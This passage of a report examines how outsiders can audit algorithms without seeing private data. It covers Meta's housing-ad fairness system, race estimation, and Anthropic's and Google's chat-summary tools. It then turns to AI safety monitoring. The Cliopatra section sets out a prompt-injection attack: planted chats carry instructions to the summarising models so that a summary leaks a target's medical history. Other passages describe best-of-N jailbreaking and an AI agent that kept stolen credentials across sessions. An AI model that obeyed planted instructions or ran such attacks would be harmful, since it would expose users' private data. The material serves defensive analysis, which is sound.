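Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white, 30% are Black and 10% belong to other groups, and that Black Americans are three times as likely as anyone else to live in a certain ZIP code. Multiplying each group's share by its relative likelihood of living there gives a ratio of 60 to 90 to 10. A person with that surname in that ZIP code therefore has a 56% chance of being Black and a 38% chance of being white. Meta uses a threshold of 50%, so it counts this person as Black.

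Meta then adds noise for differential privacy. The system collects impressions in batches, adds noise to each batch's count for each group, and adds the noisy counts to the ad's running totals (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*). After 100 batches, the noise in a total is about 10 times the noise in a single batch. The noise protects single impressions rather than a user's full set of impressions.

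VRS uses these totals to adjust who sees the ad. Whenever an ad could appear, it competes with others in an automatic auction. If some groups have seen too little of a housing ad, VRS can raise its bid for certain users. The program that makes this decision gets a numerical summary of the user and the direction of the ad's current imbalances, but not the user's race or sex.

### What the outside reviewer checked

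Meta and the Justice Department agreed on targets for coverage, the share of housing ads with variance of no more than 10% or 5%. Guidehouse, a consulting firm, checked the results every four months. Meta proposed and paid the firm, and the Justice Department had to consent to the choice. The figures below are for ads with at least 300 impressions and come from Guidehouse's 2023 and 2024 reports, both titled *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*.

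| Variance | Target, early 2023 | Result, January–April 2023 | Target since December 2023 | Result, May–August 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% or less | 80.6% | 87.6% | 90.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, 5% or less | 68.5% | 78.1% | 78.3% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, 10% or less | 69.7% | 75.6% | 80.1% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, 5% or less | 48.5% | 52.1% | 56.8% | 64.0% |

Meta also met every target for ads with more than 1,000 impressions in both periods.

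Guidehouse recalculated these percentages and got exactly the same results as Meta. However, it started from Meta's own counts for each ad, to which Meta had already added noise, so the match shows only that Meta did the last steps of the arithmetic correctly. Similarly, an auditor who added up the imaginary AI company's table of harmful conversations would be checking only the company's addition.

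Guidehouse couldn't get records of individual users, so it generated about 10,000 fictional people with surnames and ZIP codes drawn from census data. Guidehouse and Meta each estimated these people's race, and the results were close. For example, Guidehouse counted 703 Black people, and Meta counted 686 on average over 30 runs with noise. This test is stronger evidence than the recalculation because Guidehouse controlled the inputs. It still doesn't prove that Meta ran the same program on its real users, but remote attestation or a zero-knowledge proof could help show that.

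The made-up data also revealed how much the settings matter:

| Threshold for estimating race | Noise | Average variance | Ads at 5% or less | Ads at 10% or less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | No | 5.0% | 54.2% | 96.0% |
| 50% | Yes | 6.7% | 32.9% | 85.3% |
| 60% | No | 9.3% | 12.9% | 59.5% |

Noise tends to make Meta look worse. If an ad's audience matches the eligible audience perfectly, any error in the counts will create some variance. For one made-up ad, 30 runs on identical data gave variances from 2.9% to 26.3%. In 2024 Guidehouse noted that Meta replaces negative counts with zero, which can instead lower the variance of ads with few impressions.

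The threshold affected the results more than the noise did. Meta told Guidehouse that the 50% threshold was already fixed when it worked out the targets with the Justice Department, so it couldn't have chosen a threshold afterwards to pass. Guidehouse considered 50% reasonable because financial firms commonly use thresholds of 50% to 60%. The coverage figures are meaningful only for that threshold, and a reader who doesn't know this could easily mistake them for a general measure of racial fairness.

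Sources disagree about how much Guidehouse knew about the noise. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025) write in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* that Meta disclosed neither epsilon nor the batch size in its documentation or to the auditor. Guidehouse writes that Meta's agreement with the Justice Department defines the noise settings, so Guidehouse probably had them. Outsiders apparently did not, so they cannot easily tell whether an odd result comes from noise or from discrimination.

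Imana and colleagues also question why Meta needs the noise. Anyone who knows a person's surname and ZIP code can run BISG on them, and Meta sends the counts only to a reviewer who is presumably under strict legal terms. This is a fair objection to the claim that the noise protects people's estimated race. But the noise also hides whether a particular person saw the ad, which a surname doesn't reveal, as Badrinarayanan, Jain and colleagues point out in *Privacy-Preserving Race/Ethnicity Estimation for Algorithmic Bias Measurement in the U.S* (2024).

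### A test without Meta's data

Imana and colleagues tested VRS from outside by buying 36 pairs of identical ads, with VRS switched on for only one ad in each pair. They could control this because Meta applies VRS to any ad the advertiser labels as housing, even if it is for golf or a hair product. Each ad ran for a day on a budget of $20, so all 72 cost at most $1,440.

Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people who see their ads, but it does report where they are. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's public voter records, which list race, to target only Black voters in some areas and only white voters in others. The location of each impression then revealed the viewer's race without BISG.

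In all 18 pairs that tested race, variance was above 10% without VRS and below 10% with it. This is good evidence that VRS worked for housing ads, though the researchers had to estimate the eligible audience. They used the average result of the ads with VRS, which made those ads likely to look accurate. A separate check supports the estimate. About 43% of the accounts that Meta matched to the voter lists belonged to Black people, close to the 42% average for ads with VRS.

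The fairer ads reached 9.8% fewer people on average, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six tests with the hair-product ad, both groups being compared saw less of it. Imana and colleagues found that splitting the ad's budget instead reached more people in every group at a lower cost than VRS did.

They also identified weaknesses in the targets themselves:

- The targets count impressions instead of people. If the eligible audience is half women, an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero.
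- Every ad counts equally, whatever its size. Meta could meet its 81% target for race while ignoring the largest 19% of ads. In a sample of about 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions. Nobody has shown that Meta did this, but Guidehouse's percentages couldn't rule it out.

In July 2023, Meta announced in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that Guidehouse had verified its first results and that it planned to extend VRS beyond housing. Meta later extended it to job and credit ads, where no legal targets applied. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as a job or credit ad, 55–60% of its viewers were Black, compared with 60–65% without VRS and 43–44% with the housing label. They tested only one ad on three audiences, but the result suggests that VRS was much weaker where Meta used it voluntarily.

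The Justice Department and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, which tracks court cases, both give 27 June 2026 as the end of the court's oversight. The department's case page, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviews, the latest covering ads up to August 2024. It is unclear whether Meta met its targets for the remaining 22 months. Unless the parties extended it, the settlement no longer requires Meta to run VRS or report on it.

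### How errors in estimated race distort a gap

If an auditor gets people's race wrong at random, unequal treatment looks smaller than it is. Suppose an algorithm shows one job ad to an audience that is 60% Black and another to an audience that is 40% Black, a gap of 20 points. If 20% of the race labels in each group are wrong, the audiences will appear to be 56% and 44% Black, a gap of only 12 points. The auditor would need nearly three times as many viewers to distinguish this smaller gap from chance.

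In *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes*, Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2024) use simulated ads to show that an audit can miss real bias in this way, especially when the bias or the sample is small. They propose correcting for the errors, which works if the auditor can estimate the error rates from people whose race is known. In the example, dividing the measured gap by 0.6 gives the true gap of 20 points.

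But BISG's errors are not random, and they can also make a gap look too large. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people with the same surname live in two neighbourhoods. An algorithm shows an ad to 30% of the people in one neighbourhood and 50% in the other, regardless of race.

| | Black residents | White residents | Share who see the ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood A | 60 | 10 | 30% |
| Neighbourhood B | 40 | 90 | 50% |

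In total, 38% of the Black people and 48% of the white people see the ad, so the true gap is 10 points. With a threshold of 50%, BISG counts everyone in neighbourhood A as Black and everyone in neighbourhood B as white, and the measured gap is 20 points. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann cite a study of Uber users in which estimated race sometimes overstated disparities and sometimes understated them, but could still help detect which group was worse off.

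### LinkedIn's two teams

LinkedIn avoids the threshold by never assigning anyone a race. Only about 6% of its US members have told it their race or ethnicity, and those who answer may not be typical. The company tried to correct for this statistically, but the corrected results got the direction of a bias right and not its size. It now adds estimates of race or ethnicity for everyone else. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues at LinkedIn, 2026) describes a computation between the company's fairness team, which has the information about race, and its product team, which has the results of the algorithm under test.

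1. The fairness team applies randomised response to the members' own answers. With six categories, it keeps the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 5), which is 35% at an epsilon of 1 and 80% at an epsilon of 3. Otherwise, it replaces the answer with one of the other five.

2. The team uses BISG to calculate each member's probability of belonging to each group, and combines these estimates with the altered answers. It limits the probabilities so that none is close to certain.

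3. Each team encrypts its list of member IDs, and the other team encrypts it again. The order of encryption makes no difference, so a member on both lists ends up with the same code on each. The teams can match the codes without seeing each other's lists.

4. The product team encrypts each member's result, for example whether the algorithm recommended them. The fairness team multiplies the encrypted results by the probabilities and adds them up without being able to read them.

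5. The product team decrypts only the totals, and both teams delete the individual records.

In the example with two neighbourhoods, this method gives the right answer. Everyone in neighbourhood A has a 60 in 70 chance of being Black, and everyone in neighbourhood B has a 40 in 130 chance. If you weight people by these probabilities, the estimated rates are 38% and 48%. But if the algorithm had favoured white people over their Black neighbours, the method would have missed it, because neighbours with the same surname get the same probabilities.

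Badrinarayanan and colleagues, who described an earlier version of the system, list other weaknesses. BISG reportedly works less well for younger people. It also assumes that, among people of the same race, surname is unrelated to where they live. This is wrong for Koreatown in Los Angeles, where a larger share of Asian Americans are called Kim than elsewhere.

Osoba and colleagues argue that adding noise to people's answers at the start protects them better than adding noise to the results, as Meta does. However, the guarantee applies only to the 6% who answered. LinkedIn relies on rules such as legal approval and minimum group sizes to stop people from subtracting one total from another.

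The system runs in production, members can opt out, and LinkedIn has used it to test two algorithms that rank people or content. Both teams work for LinkedIn, which could in principle order them to pool their data, and no one outside the company has to take part. The design protects members against a curious employee but gives an outside auditor no evidence that the results are true. An auditor could take over the fairness team's role, but would still have to trust the product team's data.

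### Airbnb's grouped records

Airbnb's Project Lighthouse measures whether hosts accept guests at different rates depending on the guests' perceived race. An outside partner judges race from names and photos. This method suits the question better than BISG, because hosts who discriminate presumably react to what they see in a profile.

Airbnb prepares the records to satisfy *k*-anonymity and *p*-sensitivity. With *k*-anonymity, every record looks the same as at least *k* − 1 others, so if *k* is 5, anyone looking for a particular guest will find at least five matching records. This isn't enough if the partner judged all the matching guests to be Black, because the guest's perceived race is then obvious. *P*-sensitivity therefore requires each set of matching records to contain at least *p* different values for perceived race.

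Unlike differential privacy, these conditions can fail depending on what an attacker already knows. In a set with four white guests and one Black guest, someone who knows which four are white can work out that the fifth is Black. The advantage is that the acceptance rates contain no random noise, though grouping records can remove useful detail.

Basu, Berman and colleagues (2022) thank privacy researchers and civil-rights groups for reviewing their paper, *Measuring discrepancies in Airbnb guest acceptance rates using anonymized demographic data*. Airbnb gave up its copyright claims over the paper to encourage others to copy the method. Outsiders could therefore criticise the design, but doing so would not verify the acceptance rates.

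### Small groups

The small-group problem described earlier for job applicants also affects these systems, and Meta's batching can make it worse. Suppose, using invented figures, that Meta adds noise with a standard deviation of 5 to each batch of 100 impressions, and that a group accounts for 5% of an ad's impressions.

| Impressions | The group's true count | Noise in the total | Noise relative to the count |
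|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 15 | 9 | 58% |
| 30,000 | 1,500 | 87 | 6% |

The smallest cases often drop out of the measurement. The settlement's targets don't cover ads with fewer than 300 impressions. If an ad reaches fewer than ten people on a given day, Meta doesn't estimate their race and leaves them out of the racial count. Guidehouse found that these and similar gaps were too small to change whether Meta passed. That supports the overall percentages, but it doesn't show whether the people left out were treated fairly.

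Meta also puts everyone who isn't white, Black or Hispanic into a single group. If its algorithm showed an ad to too many Asian Americans and too few Native Americans, the two errors could cancel out and leave a variance of zero. LinkedIn's six categories separate these groups, but smaller groups give less reliable results.

### Research on data that nobody outside could see

In the Christchurch Call pilots, outside researchers chose their own questions. Governments and technology companies set up the Call after a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 and livestreamed the attack. One of its aims was to find out whether recommendation algorithms spread extremist content.

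OpenMined built software that let researchers study these algorithms remotely. Beers and Toner (2025), in *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies*, describe how it worked at Dailymotion, a French video platform:

1. Dailymotion loaded data about its videos, including how strongly its algorithm recommended each one, onto a secure server.

2. It gave the researchers made-up data in the same format, which they used to write and test their code.

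3. The researchers submitted the code with an explanation. They wanted to know whether the algorithm favoured sexually suggestive videos.

4. Dailymotion reviewed the proposal and approved it.

5. The code ran on the real data, and the researchers received only the result.

They found that the algorithm did not disproportionately promote highly suggestive videos. *OpenMined*, a case study on the UK government's website, adds that the software automatically enforced differential privacy, with a privacy budget set by the company that owned the data.

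Beers and Toner mention similar work with Twitter and LinkedIn. The UK case study lists only Dailymotion and LinkedIn as platforms where OpenMined deployed the software. Twitter was one of the partners that announced the project in 2022, so its role may have ended before deployment. The case study counts four outside researchers.

The case study concludes that privacy and trade secrets are no longer legitimate barriers to outside oversight. The pilots support this for simple statistics about recommendations, but they didn't test whether a company would cooperate with a hostile investigation. Dailymotion supplied the data, could reject any question and approved the code before it ran. It could have removed the most embarrassing videos before supplying the data, and the researchers could not have told. OpenMined has proposed ways to detect deleted records or a switched algorithm, but this setup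 didn't include them.

A court-approved settlement required Meta to submit to reviews, whereas Dailymotion took part voluntarily. Beers and Toner therefore want the law to make companies accept some research they would rather refuse. As an example, they cite a US bill, announced in 2021, that would require social media companies to provide data for projects vetted by the National Science Foundation.

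## Summaries of real conversations and the attacks on them

The study of Dailymotion's algorithm used structured data about videos. Conversations are free text, so someone has to read and sort them before counting anything. AI companies now use AI models to do this, turning private chats into short descriptions of what groups of users were doing.

### How Clio works

Anthropic introduced its system, Clio, in December 2024 and later renamed it Anthropic Insights. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, explain how it works:

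1. Extraction: a model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what task the user wanted help with. Its instructions are to leave out private details.

2. Clustering: the software turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. It then groups answers whose numbers are close together, so requests for wedding speeches end up in the same cluster even if users worded them differently.

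3. Minimum size: the system discards clusters with too few conversations or too few accounts.

4. Summary: a model reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a short description, again leaving out private details.

5. Privacy check: a model rates each description from 1 (could identify someone) to 5 (entirely general), and the system removes those with low ratings.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that a run on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. At that price, the imaginary company could process its 10 million monthly conversations for about $4,900, compared with $6.4 million for proving all the answers cryptographically.

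To test Clio's accuracy, the researchers generated 19,476 artificial chats on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. In a privacy audit of 5,000 real conversations, the researchers found no clusters containing private information.

The accuracy result covers only the topics of conversations. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns readers not to cite that result to support judgments about the model's behaviour, which the original paper did not validate. An auditor mostly needs such judgments, for example whether the model's help with an attack was serious.

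Clio has helped Anthropic find misuse that is hard to see in any single conversation. Anthropic used it to find a network of automated accounts that were writing spam for search engines with the free version of Claude, and banned them. The company has also used Clio to look for unexpected problems after launching new features, and to find cases where its safety classifiers flagged harmless conversations or missed harmful ones.

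Rare misuse is much harder to find this way. If 1 in 100,000 conversations is harmful, a sample of 250,000 will contain only about two or three harmful ones, too few to form a cluster. Even if the imaginary company ran Clio on all 10 million conversations, the 100 harmful ones might be too varied to be clustered together. The minimum cluster size protects users by hiding small groups, but it would also hide the conversations this auditor is looking for.

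### How planted chats can expose a real one

Clio's protections are heuristic, meaning they usually work but come with no proof. They depend on models following instructions and on clusters being large enough to hide each member. Tamkin and colleagues thought a formal guarantee such as differential privacy would be difficult to apply to detailed written descriptions, so they combined several imperfect protections.

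Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *Cliopatra*, showed that an outsider could get through all of these layers at once. They published the attack in March 2026 and revised the paper in October. Suppose an attacker knows that a 47-year-old man has trouble breathing and has probably asked a chatbot about it. The attacker wants to learn his medical history, and knows that Clio discards clusters of fewer than 50 conversations. The attack works as follows:

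1. The attacker writes chats about a man of the same age with the same symptom, so that Clio is likely to put them in the same cluster as the target's chat.

2. The chats also contain instructions to Clio's models, a form of prompt injection. These are meant to get the attacker's wording through the extraction stage unchanged and make the summary mention any medical history in the cluster.

3. The attacker submits 49 of these chats through fake accounts. If the target's chat joins them, the cluster reaches 50 and Clio publishes a summary. Otherwise, Clio discards the cluster.

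Publishing summaries only for groups of at least 50 chats does not protect a person if an attacker wrote the other 49 chats in the group. When the summary appears, the attacker knows that someone else's chat has joined the group, and any disease the summary mentions almost certainly comes from that chat.

Annamalai and colleagues tested the attack on their own copy of Clio rather than Anthropic's system. They mixed 100 synthetic medical chats, which were the targets, with 1,000 real chats from WildChat, a public dataset. The attacker knew each target's age, sex and one symptom. A language model that guessed the disease from these facts alone was right 22% of the time.

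| Models used to build Clio | Correct when the attacker always answers | Targets answered when the attacker answers only if confident | Correct among those answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 81% | 65% | 98.4% |
| Gemma | 44% | 19% | 100% |
| LLaMA | 42% | 20% | 100% |
| Claude | 39% | 17% | 100% |

The first version of the paper emphasised the 39% for Claude, and the revised version emphasises the 65% for Qwen. These figures are not directly comparable, because the 39% includes guesses the attacker made when no useful summary appeared, some of which were right by luck, while the 65% counts only targets for which the attacker found an answer in a summary. Qwen also leaked more than Claude, perhaps because Anthropic wrote Clio's instructions for Claude. The 17% for Claude is therefore the best comparison for Anthropic's own system.

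Annamalai and colleagues applied Clio's privacy check to 163 summaries that had revealed a disease, and it removed none of them. More than half received the top privacy rating of 5. The rating model's explanation was that age, sex and a common disease do not identify anyone. This is true for a stranger who reads the summary, but an attacker who already knows whom the chat is about can still learn that person's disease.

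The researchers also built a version of the attack that disguises the summary as an ordinary request for help with a research paper. With Claude, the share of leaking summaries that mentioned the target's age, sex or symptoms fell from 100% to about 15%, but the attack worked almost as often. They argue that the disguise would fool human reviewers too.

The attack becomes much less effective as the number of chats increases, because the planted chats are less likely to end up in the same cluster as the target's. With Claude, and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the share of targets exposed was:

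- 26% with 1,000 chats
- 8% with 10,000 chats
- 2% with 100,000 chats

The last figure represents only two of the 100 targets, but the attacker could still be certain about both.

The attack also works on non-medical information. In another test with Claude, the attacker extracted secret software keys from 56 of 100 chats. Those chats were easier targets than most because each included an explicit request for its key to appear unchanged.

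### Whether the attack would work on Anthropic's data

In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic considers planting chats possible but far too difficult to be worthwhile. An attacker would not know what researchers were going to ask or the dates they would cover, which Anthropic publishes only after a study. The planted chats would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough cluster, and get past automated and human review.

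Cliopatra casts doubt on the value of the review, but random sampling is a serious obstacle to the attack. Suppose the imaginary company runs Clio on 250,000 of its 10 million conversations, or 1 in 40. An attacker would have to plant about 2,000 chats to get 49 into the sample, and the target's own chat would have only a 1 in 40 chance of being included. If the attack worked 2% of the time when the target's chat was included, its overall chance of success would be about 1 in 2,000.

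A larger minimum cluster size also helps. The software developer Simon Willison quotes an Anthropic video that gives a goal of at least 1,000 users per cluster, more than the 50 conversations assumed in the attack. The attacker would then need hundreds of accounts, and the summarising model reads only a sample of each cluster. If it read 50 of 1,000 answers, it would have a 5% chance of reading the target's. Anthropic said in August that it planned to raise its minimums substantially.

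A regular audit would remove some of this protection. If the imaginary company had to answer the same question about cyberattacks every month, attackers would know the question and the dates. If it analysed every conversation instead of a sample, the target's chat would certainly be included. So evidence that Clio is safe for occasional research does not show that it would be safe for monthly audits.

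### Tests without an active attacker

Before publishing the results of its 2026 pilot with outside researchers, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks and $1,000 in Claude credits to try to identify users from them. The team could not identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the cluster's description contained phrases specific to that software. This is good evidence that ordinary readers could not identify users from those results. However, the team worked only from finished summaries, so it could not test attacks that start with planting chats.

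*CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) also tested what a passive reader could learn. The benchmark puts made-up secrets ("canaries"), such as email addresses and phone numbers, into artificial conversations and then searches the published summaries for exact copies. Mehta used 3,000 conversations, about 60% of which contained canaries, and a deliberately risky method that quoted example conversations in the summaries. Of the 52 clusters that contained canaries, 50 leaked at least one.

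Two simple safeguards reduced the measured leaks to zero. Mehta published only clusters of at least 25 conversations and used a program to remove text that looked like an email address, a phone number, a ZIP code or a canary. The number of published clusters fell from 54 to 32.

This result is consistent with Cliopatra. Mehta's filter was designed with a rough idea of what the secrets looked like, whereas "asthma" is an ordinary word that no such filter would remove. Nobody in Mehta's experiment planted chats to fill up a cluster or gave instructions to the summarising model. Mehta acknowledges that the benchmark detects only exact copies and cannot prove that a system is safe. It can catch careless mistakes, such as quoting users directly, but passing it is little evidence that a system would withstand a determined attacker.

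In *Research highlight*, the differential-privacy specialist Damien Desfontaines commented on the first version of Cliopatra, pointing out that researchers have known for decades that minimum group sizes fail against attackers who can add their own records. He argued that anyone who calls a system privacy-preserving should specify which attackers it is meant to withstand. He also thought that Clio might not need differential privacy in practice, partly because Anthropic probably wasn't sharing the results publicly. Anthropic has since publicly described the attackers it considers, as he wanted, but it has also published the pilot's clusters, which weakens his reason for thinking that heuristic protection might be enough.

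### Urania and the cost of a formal guarantee

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, describe a Google system that does similar work with differential privacy, which limits how much any one conversation can affect the published result:

1. The system turns conversations into embeddings, as Clio does, but adds noise when it calculates the centre of each cluster. It then assigns every conversation to the nearest centre.

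2. It adds noise to the size of each cluster and skips those that appear too small.

3. A model chooses up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations. The keywords must come from a fixed list of about 200, which the system can also create with differential privacy.

4. The system counts the keywords in each cluster, adds noise to the counts and keeps the most common keywords.

5. A model writes a summary from those keywords alone, without seeing any conversations.

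Planted instructions can't reach the model that writes the summary. At worst, they can influence which keywords the system picks for the planted chats. The target's chat can add only 1 to the count for "asthma". At the strictest setting that Liu and colleagues tested, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 7, so the attacker could not tell whether the word came from the target's chat or from the noise. This protection holds even if the models don't follow their instructions.

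Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public dataset of chats and compared it with a simplified version of Clio. They measured the share of topics in the simplified Clio's summaries that also appeared in Urania's. Each epsilon in the table is the sum of the privacy budgets for clustering, keyword counts, cluster sizes and the keyword list.

| Privacy setting | Total epsilon | Topics covered |
|---|---|---|
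| None | No limit | 91% |
| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low privacy setting to about 300 at the high one. Even the high setting has an epsilon well above 1, the usual limit for strong protection. Liu and colleagues suspect that the noisy clustering leaves out some kinds of conversation more than others, but they couldn't tell which, and an auditor looking for unusual behaviour would need to know.

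A language model compared the two systems' summaries and chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. In *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use* (2025), Knop and Liu suggest that common keywords make the summaries more concise and focused. But when the language model scored summaries separately, both systems averaged less than 1.4 out of 5, so it may only have been choosing the better of two poor summaries.

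Knop and Liu also report a test of whether an attacker could tell if a particular conversation was in the data. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the attacker scored 0.53 against Urania and 0.58 against the simplified Clio. Because this attack barely worked on either system, the results are weak evidence of how well they would withstand a better one.

In a stronger test, Annamalai and colleagues tried Cliopatra on a simplified version of Urania. With Claude models and an epsilon of 25, 48% of the attacker's confident answers were right, compared with 100% for Clio. Noise sometimes put an unrelated disease in the summary, so the attacker could no longer trust the answer. At an epsilon of 50, 65% were right with Claude and 100% with Qwen. Kairouz helped to develop both the attack and Urania, so he has an interest in the comparison, but the result is mathematically unsurprising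 because an epsilon as large as 50 guarantees almost no privacy.

Google has since used Urania on real conversations. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues analysed 2.1 million Gemini conversations about images and published about 800 clusters (*How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM…*, 2026). For example, almost 80% of the conversations about viral trends involved pictures of people. The total epsilon was at most 0.04 per conversation, far lower than in the original experiments.

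Random sampling makes such a low epsilon easier to achieve. If each conversation has a 1% chance of being sampled, it has a 99% chance of not affecting the result. Publishing the sample's results at an epsilon of 1 then gives every conversation an epsilon of about 0.017, as long as nobody learns which conversations were sampled. The guarantee applies to each conversation separately, so a user with 40 conversations would have a combined epsilon of up to 1.6 at Google's limit.

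Cluster summaries are still too coarse to answer many questions. *SHIP* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of which tests doctors suggest for which symptoms, a relationship that a cluster about medical advice doesn't show. Its system starts with a list of such questions, sorts the conversations into detailed categories, and publishes a table of artificial records with similar statistics. In tests on WildChat, it answered factual questions correctly about 13 percentage points more often than the best earlier private method. An auditor could use such a table to see which kinds of users got which kinds of help, if they supplied the questions beforehand and the behaviour was common enough to stand out from the noise.

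### What an auditor could verify

If the imaginary company publishes a set of summaries and none mentions cyberattacks, the auditor can't conclude that the model never helped with one, because the company chose which conversations to include. In Anthropic's pilot, the sample of coding conversations came only from consumer users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Google's team removed conversations that did not fit one of its five categories, and kept recreational clusters only if they matched trends it had found in places such as the press and social media. Both teams disclosed these choices, which were reasonable for their studies' purposes, but someone hiding an attack might well fall outside both samples.

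The wording of the questions can also skew the results. Anthropic warns that if a question asks Claude to name a problem in every conversation, Claude will find one even when there is none. Cluster titles can also exaggerate, for example by calling ordinary legal guidance "uncredentialed legal advice". A company that wanted a flattering result could instead word its questions to play down problems. The pilot's researchers tested their questions on WildChat, where they could read the conversations, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading results on Claude's users. Anthropic acknowledges that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

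The auditor can at least test the model that reads the conversations. METR, for example, compared Claude's estimates of how long programming tasks take with the actual times from an earlier study. An auditor could similarly prepare 1,000 conversations, label them by hand and ask the company to run its system on them. This would show how often the system detects serious help with an attack in those conversations, but not whether the company used the same system on its real log.

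Two runs of Anthropic's tool on the same data produce different clusters, so an auditor who reruns the analysis can't treat a mismatch as evidence of cheating. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters only to understand what those categories contain. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier Google system that classifies conversations inside secure enclaves and adds differential privacy to the totals. With remote attestation, such a design could let an auditor confirm which model and questions the company had used.

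The company may also edit the results before the auditor sees them. In the pilot, Anthropic altered or removed clusters covering about 3% to 4.3% of the conversations in each study. It shared most evidence of misuse, but withheld descriptions of how users had got around its safeguards, and told the researchers why. Withholding these was sensible for a public release. But 4.3% of a 250,000-conversation sample is more than 10,000 conversations, and three harmful ones would put the sample above the imaginary company's claimed rate.

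## Safety monitoring that keeps conversations from the AI company's staff

Published summaries are too coarse to reveal rare misuse, so AI companies also run safety monitoring software that flags individual harmful conversations. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about whether this monitoring required them to keep their business customers' conversations. By December both offered systems that search stored conversations without letting the AI company's staff read them.

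### Why Anthropic began keeping conversations

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began requiring 30 days' data retention for its new Mythos-class models, even for business customers with zero-retention contracts. The class includes Claude Mythos 5, which only approved partners can use, and Claude Fable 5, the same underlying model with extra safeguards, particularly against misuse in hacking and biology. The terms for older models did not change.

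Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* argues that some attacks become visible only across many requests. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a request, hoping one will get past the safeguards. If each variation has a 1 in 200 chance of working, an attacker who sends 500 has about a 92% chance of at least one success. A filter that checks each request separately can't connect the attempts, but one with a record of earlier requests could stop the attacker after a few dozen.

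Other attacks involve no repetition. Axios reports that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or what security tools can detect in another. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a real operation against roughly 50 organisations, in which an AI agent delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next.

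Theft of a business customer's credentials poses a similar problem. The thief's requests come from a legitimate account, so a monitor may need a record of that account's normal use to detect them.

These cases show that a monitor needs some record of earlier conversations, but it may not need their full text. A company could keep only a label for each conversation, such as "software weaknesses" or "avoiding detection". Anthropic did something similar under older zero-retention agreements by retaining the results of its safety classifiers. But labels omit details that can connect conversations. If the first of Houze's conversations was about a bank's software and the second was about the same bank's security tools, the bank's name would connect them, but the labels would be the same as if the second had been about the user's own laptop.

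Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thinks the dispute is about how much of the original text a company needs in addition to its safety signals. CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) reports his view that Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the provider to hold the alert and leave the case with the customer.

By default, Anthropic's staff can't read the conversations it keeps. If its automated systems flag a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers can look at it, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do. Anthropic deletes conversations after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them. Eligible customers can supply their own encryption keys.

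### What customers objected to

In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the policy would be unpopular and could hurt its business, but called retention "essential to detect and prevent sophisticated attacks that span multiple requests".

*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that the requirement led companies such as Microsoft to restrict internal use of the models. It also says that regulated firms couldn't adopt them because storing proprietary data violates privacy frameworks and the GDPR. That overstates the law, since the GDPR allows retention with a legal ground and a time limit. However, a bank's or hospital's own commitments may be stricter.

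Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes more specific objections, drawn from talks with more than 100 customers. If Anthropic stored their data, they would have to notify all their own customers about the new vendor and update contracts. Many also wanted their own employees to review anything the software flagged, because strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. A law firm, for example, might accept a program scanning its files for cyberattacks but be unable to let an Anthropic employee read any of them.

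### How OpenAI's Private Safety Processing works

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August and began rolling it out to API customers on 22 September. OpenAI has also published a technical white paper and an implementation guide. Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by a consultancy that advises businesses on AI, sets out what the guide requires. Combined with OpenAI's announcement, it gives the following sequence for customers with zero data retention:

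1. The model answers a request, and OpenAI's existing safety systems check that exchange on its own.

2. If a safety classifier refers the exchange for further review, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and the answer.

3. The system writes the encrypted record to the customer's own storage at Amazon or Microsoft, where it expires after 30 days. The customer must not set its storage to delete the record sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy.

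4. Automated systems examine the content of related exchanges together and look for signs of misuse.

5. If they find any, OpenAI's staff see the category and severity of the alert, but none of the text. The customer receives the full alert and can investigate it in its own systems.

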